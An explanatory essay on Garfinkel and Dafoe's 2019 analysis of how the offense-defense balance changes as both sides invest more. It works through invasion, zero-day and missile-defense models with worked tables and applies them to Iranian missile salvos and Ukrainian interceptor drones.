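# How the offense-defense balance scales with investment: Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument

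## What does it mean for the balance between attack and defense to scale?

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Political scientists have long used the idea to explain why some periods see more war than others, and most have treated the balance as a fixed property of an era's weapons and geography. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) consider whether it also changes with how much both sides invest. They open by asking whether an invasion becomes easier or harder when two neighboring countries both double the size of their armies.

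Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when their article came out in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in August 2019. Their models of ground invasions and of the search for software flaws predict that growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They first had to revise the concept of the offense-defense balance, because one standard definition ruled out any effect of scale.

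Garfinkel and Dafoe also use the concept more broadly than the writers who introduced it, who applied it only to the conquest of territory. In their usage, each balance is specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. Seizing a province and breaking into a computer network therefore have separate balances. The balance between France and Germany, which share a land border, is also separate from the balance between France and Britain, which have the Channel between them.

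### The disputed link to war

Much of the interest in the balance goes back to Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, whether or not Britain meant to.

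Jervis argued that the security dilemma gets worse as attack gets easier, and he separated two questions about the balance. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

The cost of offsetting a rival's new arms matters most in arms races. Suppose a state can restore its security by spending fifty cents on defense for every dollar its rival adds in arms. If one country adds $100 million, its neighbor answers with $50 million, the first replies with $25 million, and the total never passes $200 million. If restoring security takes two dollars instead, each reply is twice the last and the race has no natural end. Whether moving first gives an advantage matters most in a crisis. In 1914 both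 sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization, so each had a reason to attack first. Trenches and machine guns soon showed that they had overestimated the strength of offense, but by then the war had started.

Stephen Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) extends the list of dangers to ten. When conquest is easy, he argued, states negotiate less, keep more secrets, present rivals with faits accomplis and start preventive wars. Part of his reasoning is arithmetic. Suppose the ratio of forces between two states swings from 2:1 to 1:2. If an attacker needs a 3:1 advantage to conquer, neither state can conquer the other before or after the swing. If an attacker needs only 1.5:1, the same swing reverses who can conquer whom. Small changes in strength then become worth fighting over, and so does the chance to produce one by surprise attack.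 Van Evera added that leaders believe conquest is easy more often than it is, and that this belief alone creates the same dangers.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, James Fearon (1997) compared these claims with the European record and found something close to the reverse. Wars were frequent between 1648 and 1789, when they tended to be long contests of attrition, a sign that defense was strong. They were rarer between 1815 and 1914, even though they tended to be short and decisive, a sign that offense was strong. Fearon argues that offensive advantage raises the variance of outcomes. A ruler can fight over a border province with little fear of losing the capital when defense dominates. When offense dominates, war is a gamble between total victory and total defeat, so a leader who values survival may prefer to bargain. Fearon granted that two facts favor the conventional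 view. Nuclear weapons, which he counts as favoring defense, have coincided with peace among the major powers, and states with a common border fight more often than distant ones.

Van Evera replied that the argument seems deductively sound but that history offers very few policymakers who cited strong offense as a reason for caution. Part of the disagreement is over what to include in the balance. Van Evera includes diplomacy, so he concludes that much of the peaceful nineteenth century favored defense because Britain was ready to oppose aggressors. Fearon leaves diplomacy out, and by his test the same century looks like it favored offense. He reasonably objects that Van Evera's version comes close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that war is less likely when states act to avoid it. But two long periods on one continent are weak evidence for a general law of either kind, because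 a great deal else changed between them.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) presents a formal model of two identical states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, the states are worst off when offensive advantage is intermediate. While peace holds, each shift toward offense makes both worse off because each must buy more arms to deter the other. Past some point, deterrence fails and war is the only outcome. Further shifts toward offense can then help, partly because wars end after fewer operations. Extra arms also improve the odds of victory most when it makes no difference who attacks, so wartime arming peaks at that point and then declines.

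The recovery on the far side of the U comes from one state eliminating the other and never needing an army again, while the loser gets nothing from then on. Bressler and his coauthors rank strong defense first and prefer voluntary federation to conquest. They also warn that leaders have often expected quick victories but got years of attrition, as Austria-Hungary did in Serbia in 1914 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980.

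A shift toward offense that starts from very strong defense is thus bad for peace according to Jervis, Van Evera and the Bressler model. The model and the older theory differ more sharply on what happens once offense is already strong. Garfinkel and Dafoe take no side. They note that on several of these views the balance affects how often and how states fight, but they decline to draw conclusions about war and peace from their scaling results.

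### From a fixed ratio to a function

Garfinkel and Dafoe keep Jervis's question about spending and drop the one about striking first, which Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, had argued for treating as a separate concept. Their starting point is the contest success function, a tool from the economics of conflict. Let A be the attacker's investment, D the defender's investment and S the attacker's degree of success. The function F gives the success that the attacker can expect from any pair of investments:

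E[S] = F(A, D)

S might be the area of territory captured, its economic value, or 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. Bressler and colleagues use a function of the same family, but they treat the balance as a separate parameter that represents every factor except arms levels, whereas in the 2019 article the level of arms can change the balance.

In a 1995 article defending offense-defense theory, Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance as the investment ratio an attacker needs for victory. If a state must spend $3 million to attack successfully against a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. A single figure can describe the balance only if the ratio alone decides the outcome. If $3 million is just enough to defeat a $1 million defense, then $6 million must be just enough to defeat a $2 million defense, and $300 million a $100 million defense. The definition therefore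 assumes that scaling both budgets equally changes nothing. Some kinds of conflict may work that way, but only studying them would show whether they do.

Glaser and Kaufmann avoid the assumption, apparently without intending to. They divide the cost of the forces an attacker requires to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender *has deployed*, so the balance can change with the defender's investment. An attacker might need to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, but $8 million to defeat one who has spent $2 million. The balance would be 3:1 in the first case and 4:1 in the second. They still treat success as all or nothing, and as certain once the attacker has spent enough, which suits a siege better than a campaign of cyberattacks that might do a little damage or a lot.

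Garfinkel and Dafoe generalize the idea in a measure they call ratio-for-success. Choose a level of expected success s. Then:

ratio-for-success(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = s}

The balance is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacker investment that reaches the chosen level of success. Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender's investment in the numerator so that a higher value means an easier attack. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes 1/3, and the case where an attacker needs $8 million against a defender's $2 million becomes 1/4.

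Their other measure, success-from-a-ratio, holds the ratio of investments still and lets success vary. If the defender invests r times as much as the attacker, then:

success-from-a-ratio(D) = F(D/r, D)

The ratio r is the defender's spending divided by the attacker's, so the two sides spend equally when r = 1, and the attacker spends twice as much as the defender when r = 1/2. Van Evera had suggested a special case, the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources. The attacker's expected success and the ratio-for-success usually move together because, so long as extra spending never hurts the attacker, a ratio-for-success of at least r means that an attacker facing a ratio of r can expect success of at least s.

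Scaling is how either measure changes as D grows. It is offensive if the measure rises, which means attack is getting easier, and defensive if the measure falls. In offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling, the measure rises at sufficiently low levels of investment and falls at sufficiently high ones.

How the balance scales depends on what counts as investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow it to be measured in money, capability or lost utility, meaning how much worse off an actor is for having invested. For armies, capability might mean a headcount or Armored Division Equivalents, a unit that adjusts for the quality of a force. Money is the easiest to measure. Lost utility is often what matters for strategy, since a million dollars is a greater sacrifice for a poor state than for a rich one, but budgets don't show it. The choice of measure can also determine whether investment has grown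 at all. If the price of a drone halves while both sides' defense budgets stay the same, investment measured in drones doubles even though spending is unchanged.

### The half-built wall

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate scaling with a defender who builds a wall along a border. An attacker can go through any gap, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented to show how the measures behave. Suppose the border is 100 kilometers long and each kilometer of wall costs $1 million. The smallest force able to invade through a gap costs $5 million, and breaching a finished wall costs $200 million.

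| Defender's investment | Smallest investment that gets the attacker in | Ratio-for-success | Outcome if the attacker matches the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $5 million | 0.8 | Attack fails |
| $25 million | $5 million | 5 | Attack succeeds |
| $50 million | $5 million | 10 | Attack succeeds |
| $100 million | $200 million | 0.5 | Attack fails |

While the wall has a gap, the defender's extra millions add no protection. The attacker still needs to spend only $5 million, so ratio-for-success rises. Once the gap is closed, the attacker's cost increases fortyfold and ratio-for-success falls sharply. Both measures favor the attacker at moderate levels of investment and the defender at the highest levels, although no weapon has changed and neither side has learned anything. With real fortifications, the balance would not shift so abruptly.

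The historical parallel is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The line did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany exploited this gap when it invaded in 1940. Cost was a significant reason France did not extend the line further. Garfinkel and Dafoe infer that if France and Germany had both invested twice as much, the defense would plausibly have fared notably better.

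That guess is reasonable but counterfactual, and the length of the line was not France's only problem. Bressler and colleagues point out that Germany put nearly all its armor into ten independent tank divisions, while France spread more of its tanks among the infantry. A longer line would not have changed how France organized its tanks. Fearon would not count this kind of advantage as part of the offense-defense balance. He argues that when one state works out how to use a new weapon before its rivals do, the balance of power has changed, and attack in general may be no easier than before.

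### Is the concept too vague to use?

Jack Levy, a political scientist, reviewed the literature in 1984 and concluded that the offense-defense balance was too vague and broad to be useful for theory. Authors had used the term to mean the ease of taking territory, the character of weapons, the resources an attacker needs, and the incentive to strike first. Fearon, who agreed with much of this, named three obstacles to measuring an overall balance. Many innovations arrive at once, some favoring attack and others defense. The effect of each one differs from state to state, and the same weapon can serve attack or defense depending on how an army uses it.

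A contest success function deals with the vagueness fairly well. Anyone who writes one down has to state who is fighting, what counts as success and what counts as investment, which gives "the balance shifted toward offense" a definite meaning. They don't need to sort weapons into offensive and defensive kinds or find a system-wide balance, which Fearon thought nearly impossible to calculate from technology and doctrine.

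Nobody observes F directly, and defining it does not supply its values for a real pair of countries. The formal definition also doesn't capture everything that other authors mean by the balance. Fearon defines it by the difference between a state's expected utility from attacking and from defending. Suppose battles became more destructive to nearby towns, with no effect on who wins. Fighting abroad would become more attractive relative to fighting at home, so Fearon's balance would move toward offense, but F(A, D) would not change if success means territory captured.

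*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) takes Levy's complaint further. It notes that people still use the term for stability, damage, coercion, difficulty and efficiency, and argues that even with a satisfactory definition it is "probably not so useful" to ask which side the balance favors, since the goal is to push it further toward defense whatever the answer. This objection applies much less to the question of scaling, which is about the direction of change. Someone who wants to push the balance toward defense needs to know whether more investment on both sides would do that, and at what level of investment the shift would begin.

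## Why would growth on both sides help the attacker first and the defender later?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and the search for software flaws, an attack can succeed at a limited number of places, and the defender does not know which ones the attacker will use.

### Breaking through a front

The invasion model describes a single battle along a border. The defender keeps its forces near the frontier to try to stop the attacker from getting any distance inside. The front has N points where the attacker might strike. Each side can usefully concentrate a force of at most M at any one point, because troops packed more tightly get in each other's way and are easier targets for artillery. Defenders behind cover have an advantage over attackers in the open, so the attacker needs B times the defender's strength at a point to break through. B is 3 according to an old military rule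 of thumb.

Success, S, is the size of the force that gets past the line. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat it as a reasonable proxy for what the attacker can do next, such as taking territory or striking the remaining defenders from behind.

Since the defender can't tell where the attack will come, it spreads its force evenly and has D/N at each point. If it left some points thinner, the attacker would gain by aiming for them. The attacker does the opposite. Breaking through at a point costs it B × D/N in losses, however many troops it sends there, so it attacks as few points as it can and fills each one up to M. These two plans form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone. The expected size of the force that breaks through is:

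E[S] = Σ max(0, aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N)), summed over the points i = 1 to N

Here aᵢ = max(0, min(M, A − M(i − 1))) is the force the attacker puts at point i. The attacker fills the first point, then the second, and so on until it runs out of troops.

The table covers a front with 10 points, a maximum concentration of 1 unit and a break-through ratio of 2, where both sides have equal total force. Its last two columns give the ratio-for-success for an attacker who wants to get 1 unit through.

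| Force on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who survive at each point attacked | Total that breaks through | Attacking force needed to get 1 unit through | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | No force is enough | 0 |

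With 1 unit each, the attacker sends everything to one point, meets a tenth of the defending army and gets 0.8 through. With 3 units each, it can attack three points at full strength, but each now costs it 0.6. (The curve is a little bumpy between whole numbers. At 2.5 units the total is only 1.0, because a half-filled point costs as much to attack as a full one.)

When each side has 5 units, the attack fails everywhere. The attacker can send at most 1 unit to any point, and the 0.5 units defending that point would destroy all of it. A bigger attacking army wouldn't help, since the extra troops could only attack other points that are defended just as well. The defender can therefore hold the whole front with half the 10 units it would need to fill every point to the maximum. If B is 3, as in the rule of thumb, the totals for 1 to 4 units are 0.7, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, so the balance shifts to the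 defender sooner.

Crowding limits how much force the attacker can concentrate at one point, which eventually stops it from turning a larger army into a larger local advantage. Without this limit, the attacker would send its whole army to a single point, whatever the army's size. With 10 points and B = 2, it would always lose a fifth of its force and get the rest through, so growth on both sides would help it indefinitely.

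### Troops per kilometer

Military writers studied this question long before anyone put it in terms of scaling. *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness* (Biddle 1989) summarizes the British military theorist Basil Liddell Hart's argument that a defender needs a minimum number of troops for the length of its front. With that many, it can hold an unbroken line, and an attacker needs roughly a three-to-one advantage to get through. With fewer, even a modest attacking force can slip through the gaps and strike the defenders from the side or rear. He also thought that congestion would keep an attacker from fully using a very large army against a dense defense, a limit that M represents in the invasion model.

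Liddell Hart explained why density helps the defender, but his own forecasts show that density is not enough to guarantee a successful defense. In the late 1930s he judged that Poland had too few troops on its border to stop Germany and that the more densely held French frontier was safe, yet Germany overran both countries.

The most detailed earlier model is in *Defense at Low Force Levels* (Biddle, Gray and colleagues, 1991), written when NATO was planning deep troop cuts at the end of the Cold War. It describes an invasion as a race in which the attacker masses at a point of its choosing and tries to break through before the defender's reserves arrive. The terrain limits how many troops can take part in the first assault, so that number is about the same for any attacking army big enough to reach the limit. The number of defenders already at the point depends on the size of the defending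 army. If both armies shrink by half, the same assault wave can meet half as many defenders.

In their model, an attacker with no troops captures nothing, and one with very few can't hold captured ground against a counterattack. As two equal armies grow from this low level, the attacker therefore gains more ground at first. Over most of the range, however, further growth reduces the attacker's gains. This pattern is OD-scaling.

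Biddle and colleagues drew a different lesson from it, though. They found no threshold below which a defense collapses, although many analysts at the time believed that NATO's would if it fell below about one division for every 25 to 30 kilometers of front. Their curve is smooth and shallow, and they concluded that even a thinly spread army could defend effectively if the attacker's army shrank too and the defender changed its tactics, for instance by devoting more of its force to counterattack. The defender in the 2019 model can only spread out along the border, and it goes from vulnerable to impenetrable once both sides have 5 units, which looks more like Liddell Hart's threshold than Biddle's curve.

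The two models agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Biddle and colleagues tested their hypotheses with experiments on JANUS, a detailed combat simulation, so the models' agreement is not evidence from real wars.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate their model with the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944. A long Allied deception campaign left Germany unsure where the landings would come, so German forces had to cover many plausible sites. This gave the Allies a large local advantage on the beaches. They still suffered several times as many casualties as the defenders because landing from the sea is difficult, and they ran into congestion at Sword Beach. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that Germany could have defended every likely site more easily if both sides had had much larger forces, and that the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything if both forces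 had been much smaller.

Normandy has the features the model relies on (uncertainty about the target, local concentration and crowding), but it was one battle at one level of force. Any claim about what would have happened at other levels is a guess based on the model, so the battle can't also test the model.

### Finding software flaws

The second model concerns zero-days, which here means software vulnerabilities that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four Windows zero-days. The defender in this model is everyone with an interest in fixing the software, taken together.

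Suppose the software has N vulnerabilities, and that one unit of effort finds one of them until none are left. Each side's finds are random and independent of the other's, and no new vulnerabilities appear in the meantime. The attacker finds min(N, A) of them. The defender misses a share (N − min(N, D))/N, and the same share of the attacker's finds will be zero-days. So:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

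The table below uses 10 vulnerabilities. The second column assumes equal effort on both sides. The third shows the effort an attacker needs to expect one zero-day against a given defender.

| Defender's effort | Zero-days expected with equal effort | Attacker's effort needed for one zero-day | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 1.6 |
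| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | No effort is enough | 0 |

When both sides make little effort, they rarely find the same things, and almost everything the attacker finds is a zero-day. When both make a great deal of effort, the defender has already found most of what the attacker turns up. The peak comes when each has found half. (The second and fourth columns match because, for a target of one zero-day and equal effort, both measures come to D(N − D)/N.)

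At low levels of investment, the model fits an argument that the security researcher Eric Rescorla made in 2005. He claimed that defenders and attackers are unlikely to find the same vulnerabilities, so searching gives defenders little protection, and more searching by everyone would strongly favor attackers. If there are 10 vulnerabilities and the defender has found one, any vulnerability the attacker finds has only a 10% chance of being the one the defender knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe reply that this chance grows as the defender finds more. Their reply leaves open how far defenders of real software could raise it.

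The invasion model gives the same figures as the zero-day model if B is 1, meaning that attackers and defenders are evenly matched at each point. When both sides have forces of 1, 5 and 8, the attacker gets 0.9, 2.5 and 1.6 units through, respectively.

### Four conditions that produce the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe then describe a general model that includes both cases. An attack vector is a place where an attack can succeed, and all the vectors together form the attack surface. A vector is a stretch of the front in one case and a vulnerability in the other. Each side's investment gives it some coverage of each vector, up to a maximum. The two sides' coverage of a vector determines the attacker's success there, and the local results combine into an overall result, which in both cases is their sum.

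They identify four conditions that together guarantee OD-scaling, measured by success-from-a-ratio:

- **Local defense superiority:** if the defender covers a vector as fully as possible, the attacker gets approximately nothing there.
- **Defensive saturation:** above some level of investment, the defender covers every vector as fully as possible.
- **Gap exploitation:** at some lower level, the attacker is likely to have substantially more coverage than the defender on at least one vector, and to achieve something significant there.
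- **Aggregative success:** the attacker's overall success is approximately zero if it fails at every vector, and significant if it achieves something significant at even one.

With no investment, the attacker achieves nothing. At the level where gap exploitation holds, the attacker succeeds at some vector, and by aggregative success this counts toward its overall success. At the higher level where the defender saturates the surface, the attacker fails at every vector because of local defense superiority, and therefore fails overall by aggregative success. As investment grows, the attacker's success must therefore rise from zero and later fall back toward zero. The argument does not establish how high the peak is or at what level of investment it occurs.

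There is no defensive phase if attackers have the local advantage. With B = 0.5 in the invasion model, half of each attacking unit still gets through even when the defender has filled all 10 points, so success at equal force climbs to 5 units and stays there. Saturation is probably the condition most likely to fail in practice, and it is the one Garfinkel and Dafoe question in the case of missile defense.

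The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose that finding vulnerabilities gets harder as fewer remain, so that every 5 units of effort uncover only half of those a side has yet to find. The defender never finds all 10, so saturation never strictly happens. With equal efforts of 5, 10, 15 and 20, the attacker still expects about 2.5, 1.9, 1.1 and 0.6 zero-days. The decline is slower and never reaches zero, but the balance still shifts toward the defender.

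### Changing the assumptions

Both models leave out a great deal. Garfinkel and Dafoe relax the models' assumptions one at a time in an appendix and report that reasonable changes do not appear to challenge the basic mechanism. Changes to the invasion model include letting reinforcements arrive and using a more realistic rule for how armies wear each other down. Changes to the software model include adding diminishing returns to effort and correlation between what the two sides find.

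Biddle's model, which is built around the arrival of reserves, gives some independent support to the result for reinforcements. The rule for losses can change the numbers a good deal. The invasion model assumes that each side's losses are proportional to the other's initial size. Under Lanchester's square law, a standard alternative that rewards concentration more heavily, the attacker loses much less when it has a clear local advantage. If both sides deploy as before and the attacker still needs a 2:1 advantage, an attacker with 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units facing an equal force gets about 1.0, 1.8, 2.4, 2.4 or 0 units through, so it does better for longer than under the original rule and then fails more abruptly.

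Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model has only one round of conflict, in which both sides use everything they have. They expect that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they say they have not explored this in depth.

Correlation between the attacker's and defender's discoveries is the only change to the basic model that Garfinkel and Dafoe say clearly favors one side, the defender. In the basic model, the two search independently. If each finds 5 of the 10 vulnerabilities, they will on average have 2.5 in common, which leaves the attacker with 2.5 zero-days. In practice, both may look in the same places or find the same flaws easy to spot. If they have 4 in common, the attacker is left with 1. If they always find vulnerabilities in exactly the same order, an attacker who makes the same effort as the defender never gets any.

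Correlation helps the defender because it removes the gaps that the attacker relies on. In the extreme case, an attacker facing a defender with an effort of 5 needs an effort of 6 instead of 2 to get one zero-day, and the offensive phase at equal effort disappears. If the two sides instead tended to look in different places, they would share fewer finds than chance would produce, and the attacker would do better than the basic model predicts.

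### What does it mean to favor the attacker?

Attacking becomes less efficient from the start of OD-scaling, even in the first phase, when growth on both sides helps the attacker. In the zero-day formula, until the attacker runs out of vulnerabilities to find, it gets (N − D)/N zero-days for each unit of effort, where N is the number of vulnerabilities and D is the defender's effort. With 10 vulnerabilities, that is 0.9 when the defender's effort is 1, 0.5 when it is 5 and 0.2 when it is 8. The total number of zero-days rises at first only because the attacker is making more effort. The same happens in the invasion model, where the share of the attacking army that gets through falls from 80% to 60%, 40% and 20% as both forces grow from 1 unit to 2, 3 and 4.

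Ratio-for-success can also rise while attacks are taking more effort. When the defender's effort goes from 1 to 5, the effort an attacker needs to find one zero-day on average goes from 1.1 to 2. The measure still moves toward offense, because the defender's effort grows fivefold while the attacker's less than doubles.

This is consistent with Garfinkel and Dafoe's definitions, but it affects which attackers benefit from the first phase. An intelligence agency that wants as many zero-days as possible does better as its budget and the defender's grow together, until half the vulnerabilities have been found. A criminal group that searches only while a zero-day is worth more than it costs to find is worse off with every increase in defensive effort.

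The pattern is different for an attacker who needs only one way in. Suppose each side finds exactly as many of the 10 vulnerabilities as its effort allows. With equal effort, the attacker fails to get a zero-day only if both sides find exactly the same set. Its chance of getting at least one is 90% when each side finds 1 vulnerability, 99.6% when each finds 5, 98% when each finds 8, and still 90% when each finds 9. The chance falls to zero only when the defender finds all 10.

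## Does the pattern hold for air defense against missiles and drone swarms?

A defender can saturate a border because its length is limited, but the sky around a target may be too large to fill with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect missile defense not to follow the pattern, and they leave open whether defense against drone swarms would.

### A warship and its interceptors

Their missile case is a warship that relies entirely on surface-to-air missiles. Each attack vector is a path along which a missile could reach the ship, and the defender covers a path when one of its interceptors meets the missile flying along it. Investment is the number of missiles each side fires. The formula comes from a model in Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress's textbook *Combat Modeling* (2009):

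E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

E[S] is the expected number of hits on the ship, A is the number of attacking missiles and D is the number of interceptors. P is the chance that an interceptor destroys the missile it is aimed at, and Q is the chance that a missile hits the ship if no interceptor destroys it. The defender divides its interceptors evenly among the missiles, so each missile faces D/A of them and survives them all with probability (1 − P)^(D/A).

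Suppose every surviving missile hits (Q = 1), an interceptor works 80% of the time (P = 0.8), and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile. Each missile then has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of getting through.

| Attacking missiles | Expected hits with two interceptors per missile | Chance of at least one hit | Interceptors needed to keep expected hits at 0.4 | Ratio-for-success at 0.4 expected hits |
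|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 34% | 20 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 98% | 343 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 40 | Almost 100% | 4,861 | 4.9 |

If both sides fire ten times as many missiles, 4% of the attacker's missiles still get through, so the ship takes ten times as many hits. To hold expected hits at 0.4 against 100 missiles, the ship needs about 343 interceptors rather than 200. That averages 3.43 per missile, but the ship can only fire whole interceptors, so it needs 363 if it fires three at some missiles and four at others. Both measures of the balance shift toward the attacker, but ratio-for-success shifts slowly because each tenfold increase in the attack requires only about 1.4 more interceptors per missile.

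The article's formula for the attacker's success at a given ratio contains a small error. The formula is Q × D × (1 − P)^r, where r is the number of interceptors per attacking missile. An attacker facing D interceptors at that ratio has D/r missiles, so the expression should be divided by r. With 200 interceptors and a ratio of 2, the printed formula gives 8 hits instead of 4. The correction doesn't change the conclusion, because success still grows in proportion to D.

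Growth would eventually help the defender if it could surround the ship with so many interceptors that a missile on any path would hit one. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible even with an almost unlimited supply, because the interceptors would interfere with one another and endanger friendly forces. A real ship can also store and launch only so many. They conclude that missile defense probably shows purely offensive scaling. The formula can't show whether they are right, because it assumes P stays constant however crowded the sky becomes. If crowding made interceptors less reliable, the defender would do worse than the table shows.

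### Missile salvos against Israel and the Gulf states

Iran's attacks since 2024 offer a partial test. If the formula is right, the share of missiles that gets through should stay the same as salvos grow, provided the defender fires the same number of interceptors at each missile. A defensive phase would require that share to fall faster than the attack grows. For instance, if the number of missiles doubles, the interception rate has to rise from 90% to above 95% for fewer missiles to get through.

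*Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* (Fetter and Wright, 2025) reconstructs Iran's two missile attacks on Israel in 2024 from press reports and videos. In April, Iran fired 110 to 130 ballistic missiles, but about half failed on their own. Of the 50 to 70 that remained, nine or ten hit Israel, so the defenders stopped 80–87%. In October, Iran fired 181 missiles. Around Tel Aviv, where the defenders had most reason to use their interceptors, they stopped at most 80–86% of the 50 to 65 missiles that threatened the area.

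Outsiders don't know whether the defenders fired two interceptors at each missile, but if they did, these rates imply that a single interceptor worked 55–60% of the time. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* counts 30 interceptors and 15 successful interceptions in the early part of the October engagement. That could mean half the interceptors missed, or that the defenders fired in pairs and destroyed every missile they aimed at.

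In the twelve-day war of June 2025, the defenders intercepted 273 threatening missiles and let 49 through, again a rate of about 85%, according to JINSA, an American think tank that works on Israeli and US security. The formula predicts a steady rate across attacks of different sizes, but the rate also changed within the war. Israel's military acknowledged that the rate was 90–95% at the start and about 86% overall by the end, Newser reports, and during the war Iran had switched to *smaller* waves from more locations and at irregular intervals.

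The war that began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, involved far more weapons. According to *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026), Iran had launched roughly 1,560 ballistic missiles and 3,770 drones at more than a dozen countries by late March, and the defenders had stopped over 90% of them. Some of the best results came against the heaviest fire. On the first day, the United Arab Emirates reported intercepting 132 of 137 ballistic missiles, with the other five landing in the sea, and 195 of 209 drones (Binnie, *Iran conflict 2026*).

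Later salvos were much smaller, but a larger share of their missiles got through. In the first two weeks, 3% of the ballistic missiles fired at Israel hit populated areas, compared with about 27% between March 13 and 22. Cicurel attributes most of the increase to cluster warheads, which scatter dozens of small bombs over several miles, and to Israel's decision to let some of those bombs fall to save interceptors. Iran had also damaged several of the radars that guide the defense. Changes in weapons and tactics therefore outweighed any effect of scale.

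Estimates of how many interceptors the defenders used are too rough to calculate the ratio D/A. Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) reports that the Gulf states and their allies had fired at least 2,400 interceptors by March 30, against almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 drones. That would be at least two interceptors per ballistic missile if none had been fired at drones, but some were.

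The size of American stocks is also unclear. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that US forces used 1,060 to 1,430 of their 2,330 Patriot interceptors in 39 days. It estimated that they also used 190 to 290 of about 360 interceptors for THAAD, a scarcer system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitude. By July, CSIS estimated that 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors were left, a fall of about 38%, according to Army Times (2026). A week later, Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026) relayed a CNN report that nearly 80% were gone.

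The war gives some support to the doubts about saturation. On March 1, during the heaviest Iranian fire, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters. These were aircraft rather than other interceptors, but the incident shows how dangerous a crowded sky is for the defender's own side. Interceptor stocks also ran low long before anyone came close to building a wall of missiles. Cicurel estimated that by late March Bahrain had used 87% of its Patriots, and the Emirates and Kuwait about 75% each.

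Cost makes it even harder to match the attacker. Fetter and Wright estimate that an Israeli Arrow-3 interceptor costs $2–4 million and an Iranian medium-range missile probably less than $1 million. A defender who only matches the attacker's spending therefore can't afford even one Arrow-3 per missile. How much this matters depends on the warhead. Israel could tolerate an 85% interception rate because Iran's warheads were conventional. Against ten nuclear missiles, the same rate would leave an 80% chance that at least one got through. To cut that chance to 10%, the defender would need an interception rate of 99% against ten missiles and 99.8% against fifty.

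### Could defending drones fill the sky?

In 2019, large armed swarms were speculative. The few military swarms known to be in development, such as the Pentagon's Perdix, were not designed to carry weapons. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan had imagined millions of cheap drones crashing into an aircraft carrier and its escorts. Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, had suggested in 2014 that falling manufacturing costs might one day allow swarms of "billions" of drones.

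Scharre argued that numbers could substitute for quality. Even if each drone is simple and expendable, a swarm can attack from more directions, or in more waves, than a target's defenses can handle. Later in 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* described a possible race toward ever larger swarms. Attackers would benefit first because they could concentrate on poorly defended targets and parts of targets. Defensive swarms might gain the advantage later if numbers grew enough.

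The later, defensive phase is more plausible for drones than for missiles, because a defending drone could hover near the target, coordinate with its neighbors and take on several attackers in turn, whereas an interceptor missile makes only one attempt. Enough such drones could hold the airspace around a ship much as troops hold a front. Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling "plausible but far from certain" in this case. They add that their analysis matters less if the main defense turns out to be guns or area-denial weapons, which make a whole zone dangerous to enter.

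### Interceptor drones over Ukraine

The closest thing to a large-scale test is Ukraine's use of small interceptor drones against the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at its cities. This differs somewhat from the case Garfinkel and Dafoe imagined in 2019, because Shaheds are not a coordinated swarm around a single target, and Ukrainian crews generally send interceptors after individual drones instead of having them hover in formation. The missile formula may describe this better than the saturation argument, though with very cheap interceptors. Volodymyr Zelenskyy put their price at $3,000–5,000 each, compared with up to $150,000 for a Shahed, according to the trade site C-UAS Hub.

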